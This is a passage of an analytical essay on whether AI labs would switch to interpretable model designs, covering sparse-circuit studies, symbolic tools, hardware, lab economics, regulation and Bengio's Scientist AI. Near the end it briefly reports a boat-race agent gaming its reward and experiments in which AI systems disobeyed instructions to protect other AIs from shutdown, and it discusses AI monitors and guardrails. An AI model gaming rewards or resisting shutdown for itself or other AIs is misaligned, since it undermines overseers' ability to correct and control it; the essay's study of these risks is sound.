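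### Checking the circuits

A small circuit that passes a test isn't necessarily the one the full model uses. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated OpenAI's main experiments on simple English stories. As OpenAI had found, the sparse models usually had smaller circuits than the dense one. But the method for finding circuits could also find ones that weren't there.

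Drori invented a nonsense task in which the model had to follow a clause about a man with "is" and a clause about a woman with "when". Nothing in the training stories would teach a model to do this, but by switching off selected parts of the model, the algorithm found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

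Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged him". A model can get the pronoun right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Both rules work if the two people always have opposite genders, as they did in the examples Drori used to find circuits. When both people were men or both were women, the full model was still right 81% of the time, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. Many of the circuits did use that rule and were nearly always wrong on these sentences.

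A bank could be misled in the same way. If every applicant with high debts in its test cases had also missed payments, a circuit might show a rule about debts when the model was using missed payments. Drori blames the method for finding circuits rather than the sparse models. The work came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, so one lab's programme supported a careful check of another lab's method.

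In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) avoided the problem by studying individual weights instead of circuits. They deleted one nonzero weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speaking", and the researchers tested the rule on new text.

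| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, another dense model | 0.4% |

This is good evidence that sparse models are easier to read, since it doesn't depend on the method Drori criticised. But it leaves 85% of the nonzero weights in the best model unexplained, and the rules describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the answer.

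Comparing a sparse model with a dense one is also hard. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained both kinds to write steps of short logical proofs. The two models seemed to rely on many of the same attention components, but much of the overlap disappeared when the researchers broke ties between equally ranked components at random. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) starts from a dense model and trains it further to use fewer attention connections. The simplified model's mechanisms match the original's better than chance, but only partly, which is a problem if a lab wants to use the simplified model to explain the original rather than sell it.

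Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, work on a finished model instead of training a new one. They approximate a table of its weights as the product of two tables that are mostly zeros. Each unit between the two tables reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so researchers can trace it. The method needs less than 1% of the data that comparable methods use, and they applied it to one table in a model with 27 billion weights. If it works on whole models of that size, a lab could get some of the benefit of sparse training while keeping its dense model.

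Interpretable models can also be used to test post-hoc methods for explaining opaque ones. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, built a small model in which only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. Because they knew which neurons produced each output, they could check whether post-hoc methods recovered them. Transcoders, the kind of substitute used in circuit tracing, came considerably closer to doing so than sparse autoencoders. Such tests help to improve the tools for explaining opaque models, which benefits the established developers.

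### Anthropic's earlier attempt

Anthropic tried an interpretable design in 2022, well before any of this. It changed the formula that determines how strongly each neuron in a layer responds. The new formula, the softmax linear unit or SoLU, multiplies each neuron's input by its share of the layer's total, after raising *e* to the power of each input:

output = x × eˣ ÷ (sum of eˣ over all neurons in the layer)

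If three neurons have inputs of 4, 1 and 1, their outputs are about 3.64, 0.05 and 0.05. The strongest neuron keeps most of its signal and suppresses the others almost completely, which makes the model more likely to use one neuron per concept. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's summary, more neurons responded to a single recognisable concept, and the models predicted text as well as before.

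The weak signals don't disappear, however. Anthropic added a step that rescaled the outputs because the models did worse without it, and rescaling can make a small signal large enough to matter. Korznikov and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers recognised that the method might hide tangled neurons instead of removing them.

Anthropic first tried to make models interpretable by design, encouraging sparse activity to stop neurons from mixing concepts. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), its researchers wrote that counterexamples had persuaded them this wasn't enough. They turned to post-hoc methods, extracting features from finished models, which eventually led to circuit tracing. The economic theories would attribute this move to the profits from existing models, but Anthropic had no commercial chatbot in 2022, so the technical explanation is more convincing.

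### What happened to the carburettor

An incumbent can also keep its own technology and borrow a component from another. Nathan Furr and Daniel Snow studied this in *Intergenerational Hybrids* (2015), again in the carburettor industry. Electronic fuel injection used sensors and a small computer to calculate how much fuel an engine needed. Some manufacturers added sensors and a computer to the carburettor, which still mixed the fuel and air mechanically but could now adjust the mixture as the engine ran.

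Furr and Snow distinguish two benefits of such a hybrid. A "spillback" improves the old product, as when electronics made carburettors more precise. A "spillforward" prepares the firm for the new product, because engineers who put a computer on a carburettor learn something about fuel injection. They found evidence of both. The evidence for spillforwards is harder to interpret, because the firms that built good hybrids may have had better engineers, who would have done well at fuel injection anyway.

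The distinction is useful for AI because the same hybrid could either prolong a lab's use of opaque models or prepare the lab to replace them. So far, the labs' borrowing from symbolic AI looks mostly like spillback, the first of these.

### Running code and checking proofs

The most common hybrid is a language model that can run code. When asked for the ratio of an applicant's debts to her income, the model writes a line of Python, ordinary software runs it, and the model reads the result. The software is symbolic and predictable, and a person can check the line of code.

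But the model still chooses what to write. For the woman whose loan the bank refused, it might write 1,500 ÷ 3,000 and get 50%, still counting the car loan she has paid off. The arithmetic is right, and the code shows which number the model used, but not why it included the car loan or whether the ratio affected the decision.

Proof checkers work in a similar way. Lean, which began at Microsoft Research in 2013, is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs for a computer to check. One exercise that Sheng and Fu gave their models is to prove "*p* and *q*" from a proof of *p* and a proof of *q*. The right answer is a command that joins the two proofs. If a model supplied the proof of *p* twice, Lean would reject the answer.

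Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combines a neural network with Lean. The network proposes steps in a proof, a search program explores the promising ones, and Lean checks them. Successful proofs become training data, so the network gets better at proposing steps. For the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof then solved three of the six, and with a companion system for geometry it reached silver-medal standard.

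The translation matters because Lean checks only the statement it is given. For whole numbers from zero upwards, Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 because negative numbers aren't available. Someone who forgot this could state a theorem that was true in Lean but false in ordinary arithmetic, and Lean would accept a correct proof of it.

OpenAI has since used Lean on a larger scale. In October 2026 it published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that results without formal proofs could contain errors. The release is an unusually clear case of output verification, because mathematicians outside OpenAI could check the Lean proofs on their own computers even though they couldn't see the model.

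These tools also make opaque models more capable. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* explains that labs now train models on tasks whose answers software can check automatically, and credits this training with much of their recent progress in reasoning and coding. A reliable checker gives reinforcement learning a reliable score. This use of a tool from the verification tradition has therefore raised the performance that an interpretable rival has to match.

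Labs could go further by having their models write interpretable systems. A bank, for example, might ask a language model to write a short list of lending rules once, have people review the list, and then use it instead of the model for every applicant. The bank could even ask for a proof that a higher income never leads to a refusal. Each decision would then come from rules that people can read and verify, even though an opaque model wrote them. This would work only for decisions that a program of manageable size can make, but lending may well be one of them. For such uses, a lab could offer much of what an interpretable rival offers without changing its model's architecture.

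### Does this vindicate symbolic AI?

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of relying on neural networks alone, argued in 2025 that the labs had accidentally vindicated neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic methods. OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 did better on hard problems when they could use tools such as a code interpreter. Marcus reasoned that if neural networks need symbolic software to perform best, making them larger wasn't enough.

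One reply draws on what Richard Sutton called the bitter lesson, that general methods with plenty of computing usually beat methods that build in human knowledge. A code interpreter contains no expert's rules about medicine or lending, and the model learns from training when to use it and what code to write. On this view, a model with a code interpreter is more like a person with a calculator than like the expert systems of the 1980s.

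Results in mathematics also complicate Marcus's claim. In 2025, a year after AlphaProof's silver-medal result, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold-medal standard at the olympiad with language models that wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without Lean. So the symbolic part wasn't essential to finding the proofs, though OpenAI's use of Lean for its manuscripts suggests it is still useful for checking them.

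Marcus seems right that symbolic tools are useful and that labs rely on them more than talk of pure scaling implies, but that doesn't mean hand-built symbolic reasoning belongs inside the model. Some start-ups are betting that it does. Unreasonable Labs, which raised $13.5 million in March, combines language models with structured concepts. It presented a design for a strong, light, flexible sheet modelled on a butterfly's wing. When a writer and an editor at Transformer gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same problem, it produced a similar design that looked passable to them, though neither is an expert.

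The dispute matters less for interpretability than it appears to, because even if Marcus is right about capability, adding a symbolic tool to a neural network leaves the network as hard to interpret as before.

### Investments and hires

Anthropic has invested in at least one interpretability company, Goodfire. The start-up raised $50 million in April 2025, of which Anthropic reportedly contributed about $1 million. Amodei described the investment as a bet on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to work out how networks compute their answers.

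Goodfire's early product helped customers find and adjust features inside existing open models. This was much closer to Anthropic's own research than to Steerling-8B, and Goodfire's success would make opaque models easier to defend. Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, far more than Guide Labs' seed round. So far, investors seem more willing to fund companies that explain the models customers already use than companies that try to replace them.

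OpenAI's most prominent recent hire is Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. He was jointly leading Google's work on Gemini when he left in 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. eWeek's *OpenAI Hires Google AI Veteran Noam Shazeer After $2.7B Character.AI Deal* cites the data company Dealroom as saying he will lead research on AI architecture. The publication Transformer also says OpenAI hired him to study new architectures. Neither mentions interpretability as a goal.

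Shazeer's work has one weak link to interpretable models. He helped develop the modern mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's weights for each token, and Gao and colleagues suggest combining it with weight sparsity to make sparse models more efficient and perhaps easier to interpret. But Korznikov and colleagues point out that ordinary mixture-of-experts models aren't designed to be interpretable and that their active parts still mix unrelated concepts. If Shazeer leads OpenAI to a completely new architecture, its models could still be just as opaque.

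Shazeer's earlier move shows how a lab can get a smaller company's technology, and the people who understand it, without buying the company. In 2024 Google arranged a $2.7 billion deal with Character.AI, the chatbot company he had co-founded. According to Quartz (2026), Google got non-exclusive rights to the company's technology, Shazeer had to return to Google, and Character.AI remained a separate legal entity. A lab that wanted Guide Labs' concept module could make the same kind of deal, and a list of acquisitions wouldn't include it. No such deal with Guide Labs or Logical Intelligence appears to be public.

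## What would make a leading lab switch, and would delay harm safety?

A leading lab would probably switch if its present models stopped improving, or if the law required something those models couldn't provide. It has the chips, data and money to move quickly if the new design can make good use of them, but it could easily misjudge the design at first. Whether a slow switch harms safety depends on what replaces the transformer, because some candidates are easier to interpret than today's models and others may be more dangerous.

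### How quickly could a lab change?

The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that a switch could be fast. He is answering people who think human-level AI is far away because it needs a new approach. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, but in his account developers spent most of that time scaling up. The computing power now exists, so a lab willing to bet on a new approach could soon train a very large version of it.

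The figures for a readable model support him. Meta planned to have 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2024, according to Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*. Guide Labs' main training run for Steerling-8B took about 161,000 chip-hours. Spread perfectly over that many chips of similar speed, the run would take less than half an hour. (No software spreads work perfectly, and a competitive model would need far more training. But a shortage of chips isn't what stops a lab from trying.)

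Alexander also estimates when an approach as important as the transformer might arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. A simple version that reproduces his figures is

chance of lasting at least *t* more years = *a* ÷ (*a* + *t*)

where *a* is the thing's present age. The transformer is nine years old, so it has an even chance of lasting another nine years. Its chance of lasting another three is 9 ÷ 12, or 75%, which leaves a 25% chance that something as important appears sooner. This is a rule of thumb applied to one date, so it deserves little weight. It also concerns approaches that would be more capable, and there is no particular reason to expect the next one to be interpretable.

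He thinks labs won't risk a new approach while more computing power still improves the old one. If those improvements stopped, he expects a few months of confusion while labs tried out existing proposals. A readable design would have to be among those proposals, with enough testing behind it to look promising. It would also have to compete on capability, since labs would be looking for a way to keep improving it.

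Labs are already interested in other ideas. Transformer quotes Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, as putting the chance that one or two big ideas needed for human-level AI are still missing at roughly 50%. He was not talking about making models readable.

### What a lab would keep

In 1986 the economist David Teece proposed that who profits from an invention depends on whether the inventor can stop others from copying it and on who owns the complementary assets. These are whatever else a firm needs to turn the invention into something people will buy.

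Azoulay and colleagues apply this to AI and identify six such assets: computing, the systems that run finished models for customers, safety procedures, benchmarks, training data, and user feedback. They expect a few large firms to dominate because newcomers lack these assets, and they consider patents and secrecy much less important. They expect most newcomers to build applications on top of the large firms' models.

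A leak in 2023 gave leading labs some evidence that losing control of a model matters less than one might expect, at least for firms with a leading lab's other advantages. About a week after Meta began sharing its Llama model with approved researchers, someone posted the weights online. Outsiders produced a string of improved versions within a month. By the end of the year, start-ups and academic groups had built 30% of their new language models on Llama or its direct descendants. Yet customers still adopted models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in large numbers.

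This is bad news for a company like Guide Labs, which has published a long technical report and released its model's weights. A lab could copy much of the design without buying the company. It could also wait to see whether customers want such a model, since it can probably catch up later. Strong complementary assets therefore make a switch easier but less urgent.

The assets keep their value only if the new kind of model can use them. Azoulay and colleagues note that technical change can make an asset less valuable. For example, cheaper ways of adapting a finished model can reduce the need for huge computing centres. The table below adds craft knowledge and trained weights to their six assets and sorts all eight by what a lab could carry over to an interpretable model. The sorting is an inference from the designs described in earlier sections.

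| Asset | What a lab could keep | What it might have to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | Nearly everything, if the model multiplies solid blocks of numbers | Much of it, if the model consists mostly of scattered zeros |
| Systems for running models | Networks, customer accounts, monitoring | Software tuned to writing one token after another |
| Safety procedures | Tests of behaviour, staff who handle incidents | Tools fitted to the old model's internals |
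| Benchmarks | Tests of capability | Tests of whether the readable parts are accurate |
| Training data | The raw text | Labels for concepts, or for who said what |
| User feedback | Records of what people ask for and like | Ratings that correct habits of the old model |
| Craft knowledge | Experience of running very large training jobs | Settings and shortcuts that suited the old design |
| Trained weights | Most of them, if the lab adapts an existing model | All of them, if it starts from scratch |

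A lab that adopted something like Steerling-8B or Scientist AI would keep using most of its existing assets, but switching to OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers would lose it much of the benefit of its chips, which are its most expensive asset.

### Chips that suit one kind of model

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Unsuitable hardware held back neural networks for decades. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the end of the 1980s, but processors fetched data from memory through a single channel, which could not keep up when training networks with many layers. Graphics chips, developed for games and films, can do many simple multiplications at once. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that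 recognised cats. A year later another team solved the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

The same chips now put designs that don't fit them at a disadvantage. Hooker's example is the capsule network, an image-recognition design meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. Capsule networks run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built around large multiplications. Nobody knows whether they would have succeeded on better-suited hardware, and this kind of argument is hard to test because researchers can rarely repeat the competition between designs on different machines.

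Weight-sparse transformers have the same problem. Hooker thought in 2020 that the next few generations of chips or software would probably fix it. Five years later, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI still faced a large penalty on Nvidia's H100, so Hooker's prediction looks too optimistic so far.

Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million and takes two to three years. Even if the cost has since risen tenfold, a lab that raises tens of billions could pay it. The time is the bigger obstacle, and it is hard to reconcile with the few months that Alexander allows for a switch. To recover their costs, chipmakers also need a use that will last more than three years. They would want evidence that a new AI design would last, but it might be impossible to produce that evidence without the chips.

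Researchers can influence which chips get made, as *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) points out. They can write algorithms and software for a kind of chip before it is widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to make it. A large developer is better placed to do this than a start-up, and Google, which designs its own chips, is probably best placed.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) suggests that hardware tuned to transformers could also hold back text diffusion, the method Steerling-8B uses to generate text. That seems a smaller worry because Steerling-8B consists mainly of ordinary transformer layers, so the chips should suit it, although the software for running it may lag behind. Scientist AI can use whatever kind of network works best. The hardware lottery is therefore a strong reason to doubt that labs will adopt weight-sparse transformers, but not a strong reason to doubt that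 they will adopt Steerling-8B or Scientist AI.

### Why a small change can be hard to see

Even if the chips suit the new design, a lab might fail to understand what is new about it. *Architectural Innovation* (Henderson and Clark, 1990) studied the makers of optical chip-printing machines. Henderson's later work describes how this technology kept beating X-rays, but its long survival did not protect the firms that sold it. The machines went through four redesigns between the 1960s and 1986, and each time a new firm took the lead.

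| Type of machine | Leader and share of sales | Share of the previous type's leader |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Cobilt, 44% | |
| Proximity | Canon, 67% | Cobilt, none listed |
| Scanner | Perkin-Elmer, 78% | Canon, 21% |
| First stepper | GCA, 55% | Perkin-Elmer, 10% |
| Second stepper | Nikon, 70% | GCA, 12% |

These redesigns required little new science. Each used familiar parts but changed how they worked together, which Henderson and Clark call architectural innovation. (They use "architecture" only for the links between parts, which is narrower than its usual meaning in AI.) In nearly every case the old leader invested heavily in the new type of machine and still failed.

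Their explanation is that a firm organises itself around its existing product. Engineers who work on parts that affect each other learn to talk regularly, and everyone learns which information to ignore. These habits save time until the important connections between parts change. People may then believe they already understand the new product because its parts are familiar, whereas a completely new technology would make it obvious that they have to learn something.

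A company called Kasper made contact machines, which pressed a patterned mask against the silicon wafer and often damaged one or the other. A proximity machine avoids the damage by holding the mask slightly above the wafer. Kasper's machines already had a mechanism for separating the mask and wafer while an operator lined them up, so the company modified it a little and sold the result as a proximity machine. But the mechanism wasn't accurate enough to hold the exact gap now needed while the light was on.

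When customers complained, Kasper blamed their wafer processing, because processing errors had usually caused the problems with its older machines. Canon then brought out a proximity machine with a redesigned mechanism. Kasper's engineers evaluated it by the standards they used for their own products and called it a copy. Kasper left the industry in 1981. GCA later called Nikon's stepper a copy too.

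The evidence comes from one industry, which Henderson and Clark chose partly because it offered several examples. Much of it comes from people explaining failures years later. Kasper also had manufacturing problems and frequent changes of management. Still, two firms separately dismissed the machine that was about to beat each of them as a copy of their own.

An AI lab could make Kasper's mistake with a readable model. If its engineers judged Steerling-8B by the usual benchmarks, they would see a weak model with an extra module. They might add a similar module to one of their own models and then apply their usual reinforcement learning, which rewards results. The model could learn to get those results through the unlabelled remainder, leaving the named concepts with little influence. The product would have all the same parts as a readable model, and the lab couldn't tell the difference from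 its benchmark scores.

Labs have handled other changes well. In the last few years they have all learned to train models on human feedback and to have them reason step by step before answering, but those changes raised scores that the labs were already watching. Google's history is more mixed. According to *Transformer*, its researchers introduced the transformer, but OpenAI worked out how to scale it up and sell it, and Google had to rush to catch up. Google recovered, helped by the kind of assets that Azoulay and colleagues describe.

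### Bengio's offer to the labs

Yoshua Bengio has tried to make Scientist AI easy for a lab to adopt. In an interview recorded in April 2026 for the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said he didn't expect it to cost significantly more or less than today's models. A lab could use the same kind of network and the same raw text, and would change only the training objective and how the text is labelled. Improvements that labs make to their current models, such as better memory, would carry over.

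How much a lab would pay depends on how it used the system. A predictor used as a guardrail to check an existing AI agent's actions would roughly double the computing bill if it were as large as the agent. Bengio thinks it could be smaller, because it would specialise in predicting harm. He also points out that a lab using a full-sized language model as a monitor already pays that much for a monitor it can't fully trust. Training a finished model further with the new method would be cheaper than training one from scratch, but the mathematical guarantee would no longer apply. To get the guarantee, a lab would have to train a full-sized model from scratch, which Bengio expects to cost billions.

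Labs mostly want to sell agents, and a system that only predicts is a poor substitute for one. Bengio now says he can build an agent from the predictor by using it to estimate how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm. He believes similar mathematics would keep the agent safe, but he said he had spoken little about this work in public.

Bengio even expects Scientist AI to be more capable than current models, because it would have to reason in explicit steps about causes. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, doubted this, since the companies would presumably be investing heavily if it were true. Bengio replied that the companies didn't really understand the idea, partly because he hadn't yet published the mathematics. He added that they lack attention more than money, because competition keeps them focused on small improvements to their existing method.

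The explanation about attention fits Henderson and Clark's account of how firms filter information. The explanation about unpublished mathematics no longer applies, because Bengio and colleagues have since released their paper. If labs read the paper and still ignore the idea, Wiblin's doubt will look stronger.

Wiblin suggested that a company already behind in the current race might be more willing to take the risk. A leader that moved a fifth of its staff to Scientist AI would fall behind its main competitor if the project failed, while a company already behind would have less to lose, which is another case of the replacement effect. Neither man could name an obvious candidate. The company would need a great deal of computing power and poor prospects with its current models, and few companies have both.

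### Would it come too late?

Wiblin also reports that unnamed critics think Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because leading models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

The timetable supports this to some extent. In April 2026, Bengio wanted another year or two to build convincing demonstrations. LawZero plans to train models with fewer than about 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. It will also try further training on larger existing models, to see whether they become less deceptive without becoming less capable. Bengio wouldn't expect anyone to pay for a full-sized version until that work is done. A lab that waited for the results would therefore be unlikely to start before 2027 or 2028, and would still have to train and test the model.

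Even the demonstrations may be hard to interpret. LawZero has found that most of the open models it tried score worse on benchmarks after a little further training, whatever the data. Bengio suspects the models' developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks. A lower score after Scientist AI training might therefore mean that honesty reduces capability, or only that the original score was inflated.

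Bengio answers the critics on both moral and practical grounds. He considers even a 1% chance of catastrophe unacceptable, so he would try a promising method without any assurance that it would be ready in time. He also argues that the work should produce something useful at each stage. A rough guardrail without the full guarantee could reduce the danger from existing agents, leaving more time to build the complete version.

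The objection is strong against the complete version but much weaker against the guardrail. It also doesn't account for the possibility that progress slows. If Alexander is right that labs would turn to existing proposals once scaling stopped working, a tested small model could matter a great deal, even if every lab had ignored it until then.

A guardrail might also postpone the switch that Bengio eventually wants. A lab that could make its current agents acceptably safe by adding one would have less reason to replace them. He seems comfortable with that, since he thinks everyone needs time most.

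### What the rules reward

A law could change a lab's incentives even while transformers keep improving, but only if opaque models could not comply with it. The European Union's AI Act classes credit scoring as a high-risk use, so developers of credit-scoring systems must make them transparent enough for a bank to interpret and use the output properly. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in some decisions about them. For the most powerful general-purpose models, it requires evaluations that include deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave. None of these provisions explicitly requires that people be able to read the model's internal computation, so a lab could plausibly meet them with an opaque model by testing it well and adding explanations afterwards.

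Labs have lobbied over how much AI laws should cover. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose models as inherently high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to write safety plans and hire outside auditors. Anthropic asked for amendments and later said that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. These arguments were about which companies the rules should cover and who should enforce them. A developer of opaque models could have complied with the California bill, so the episode is weak evidence of how labs would respond to a rule that favoured interpretable ones.

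Rules that stop short of requiring a new technology can lead companies to improve the old one instead. Bocconi University's *The Sailing Ship Effect* describes a study of the car industry by the economist Nicoletta Corrocher and three colleagues, who used international data from 2005 to 2021. They found that moderately strict environmental policies led carmakers to improve their combustion engines. These policies mostly limited engine emissions, so a better engine was enough to comply. Only very strict policies, together with favourable demand and technology, were associated with a large move to electric cars.

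This differs from the sailing ship effect because the pressure comes from the regulator rather than the rival. But the outcome is similar, and may help explain the long plateau in combustion-engine patents that Sick and colleagues found. For AI, the equivalent of an emissions limit would be a rule requiring lenders to explain each loan refusal. Labs would respond by improving their explanations of opaque models.

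Uncertain rules may have a similar effect. Bocconi's article makes this point about proposals to soften Europe's planned 2035 ban on new petrol and diesel cars, though this is the article's own comment, not a result it reports from the study. Suppose a new law will require banks to use readable models, but legislators may weaken it before it takes effect. A lab can prepare in one of two ways.

| | Cost | Income if the law stays | Income if the law weakens |
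|---|---|---|---|
| Build a readable model | 100 | 150 | 30 |
| Improve explanations of the old model | 20 | 0 | 60 |

If the law has a 90% chance of staying as it is, switching to the readable model earns an average profit of 38, while keeping the old model and adding explanations loses 14. At 60%, switching earns 2 and adding explanations earns 4, so the lab would keep its old model even though it thought the law would probably survive. The lab would also gain from lobbying to weaken the law, which would make the law less likely to survive.

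Azoulay and colleagues warn that strict safety requirements could strengthen the leading firms, which can best afford to comply. They compare this with the increase in concentration among web service suppliers after Europe's privacy law took effect. A law requiring readable models might lead the labs to switch but still leave Guide Labs without a market.

### Do convincing explanations keep better designs away?

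Critics of post-hoc interpretability fear that adequate-looking explanations will remove the pressure to build anything better. This would do harm only if customers or regulators who were ready to insist on readable models accepted the explanations instead, and if the remaining danger outweighed the good the explanations do.

Suppose that opaque systems cause two serious incidents a year, that readable ones would cause one, and that customers would switch to readable systems after five years if they had no explanations of the opaque ones. Useful explanations would delay the switch but prevent a quarter of the opaque systems' incidents. Explanations that are merely convincing would delay the switch without preventing any incidents.

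| Explanations | Customers switch after | Incidents in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 years | 15 |
| Useful | 8 years | 14 |
| Useful | 10 years | 15 |
| Merely convincing | 8 years | 18 |

Only useful explanations can justify a delay in switching, and they can justify a fairly long one. Their quality therefore matters more than the motives of the people who produce them. On current evidence, Anthropic's methods fall somewhere between useful and merely convincing, depending on the case.

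The history of risk scores is a reason to doubt that opaque models need explanations to stay in use. American courts kept COMPAS without good explanations of its scores and despite a free alternative, so taking explanations away would not have made them switch. The critics' argument is stronger in lending, where the law requires lenders to give reasons and an opaque model that couldn't supply any would be hard to use. It would be stronger still if a readable model were good enough to replace the opaque one. While the readable alternatives remain much weaker, a bank that rejected its opaque model's explanations might go back to a list of rules, which could be an improvement but wouldn't help Guide Labs much.

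### Explaining today's models or building new ones

People who work on existing models reply that those are the models people use. Wiblin supposes that the present course has a 50% chance of ending in disaster, and that fixing the worst problems in current models would reduce this to 10%. A perfectly safe new design could then remove only the last 10 percentage points, so it would be worth a quarter as much as the fixes that removed the first 40. Wiblin calls a 10% risk preposterous, but thinks this reasoning explains why most people entering the field choose to work on current models.

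Bengio answered that the two kinds of work aren't mutually exclusive, and that labs could develop a safe alternative for a fraction of what they now spend. The comparison has a further problem, because the 40 points are the result of everyone's work on current models, while a researcher choosing a project should care about what one more person would add. Suppose another hundred people could reduce the risk from 10% to 9.5% by working on current models, where thousands already work. If the same hundred had a one-in-ten chance of producing a design that removed the risk entirely, they would reduce it by one percentage point on average. If their chance were one in fifty, they would reduce it by only 0.2 points and should work on current models instead. The choice depends on how many people already work in each field and how likely the new design is to succeed, and people can disagree about these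 even if they agree about everything else.

The case for explaining current models also assumes that the methods for explaining them work. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott argued in 2025 that mechanistic interpretability had produced little of practical use despite years of effort. They thought researchers were studying models at the wrong level. A large model may be too complicated to summarise in terms of its smallest parts, much as nobody forecasts the weather by following individual molecules. They preferred to study broad patterns of activity and learn to control those.

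The later work on the Jacobian lens partly addresses their objection, since it let researchers change models' answers in predictable ways. But it also moves away from tracing every small part, as they recommended. Their objection also applies to some of the alternatives. If a task is too complicated for any short explanation of a model to be complete, a readable model that does the same task can't have a short, complete explanation either. Parts of the readable model could still be easier to check, and that may be enough for a bank.

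### A new kind of model could be worse

All of this assumes that the transformer's replacement would be safer. Adam Marblestone, who runs the research organisation Convergent Research and used to work at DeepMind, told the publication Transformer that an approach based more closely on the brain "might be pretty dangerous." Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they pick up something close to ordinary human values, which developers can then adjust. A system that learned only from trial and error would have no such starting point. In an early OpenAI experiment, an agent that was supposed to win a boat race learned to drive in circles collecting points instead. Marblestone suggests that people may have "dodged a bullet" by building language models first.

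Bengio sees the same human influence as a danger. He thinks models that imitate people also pick up a human drive for self-preservation, and he cites experiments in which AI systems disobeyed instructions in order to protect other AI systems from shutdown. Both men could be right, since ordinary human values include a strong wish to stay alive. They agree that reinforcement learning can produce goals that nobody chose. Labs increasingly rely on it to improve their language models, so the advantage Marblestone describes may already be shrinking.

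Delay would therefore harm safety if the alternative were a working version of Scientist AI, but might help if it were a powerful system that never learned from human writing. Investors have put far more money into Ineffable Intelligence, which is pursuing the second kind of system, than into Guide Labs. If scaling stalls and labs look for alternatives, the best-tested proposals will probably be the ones investors chose for their capability.
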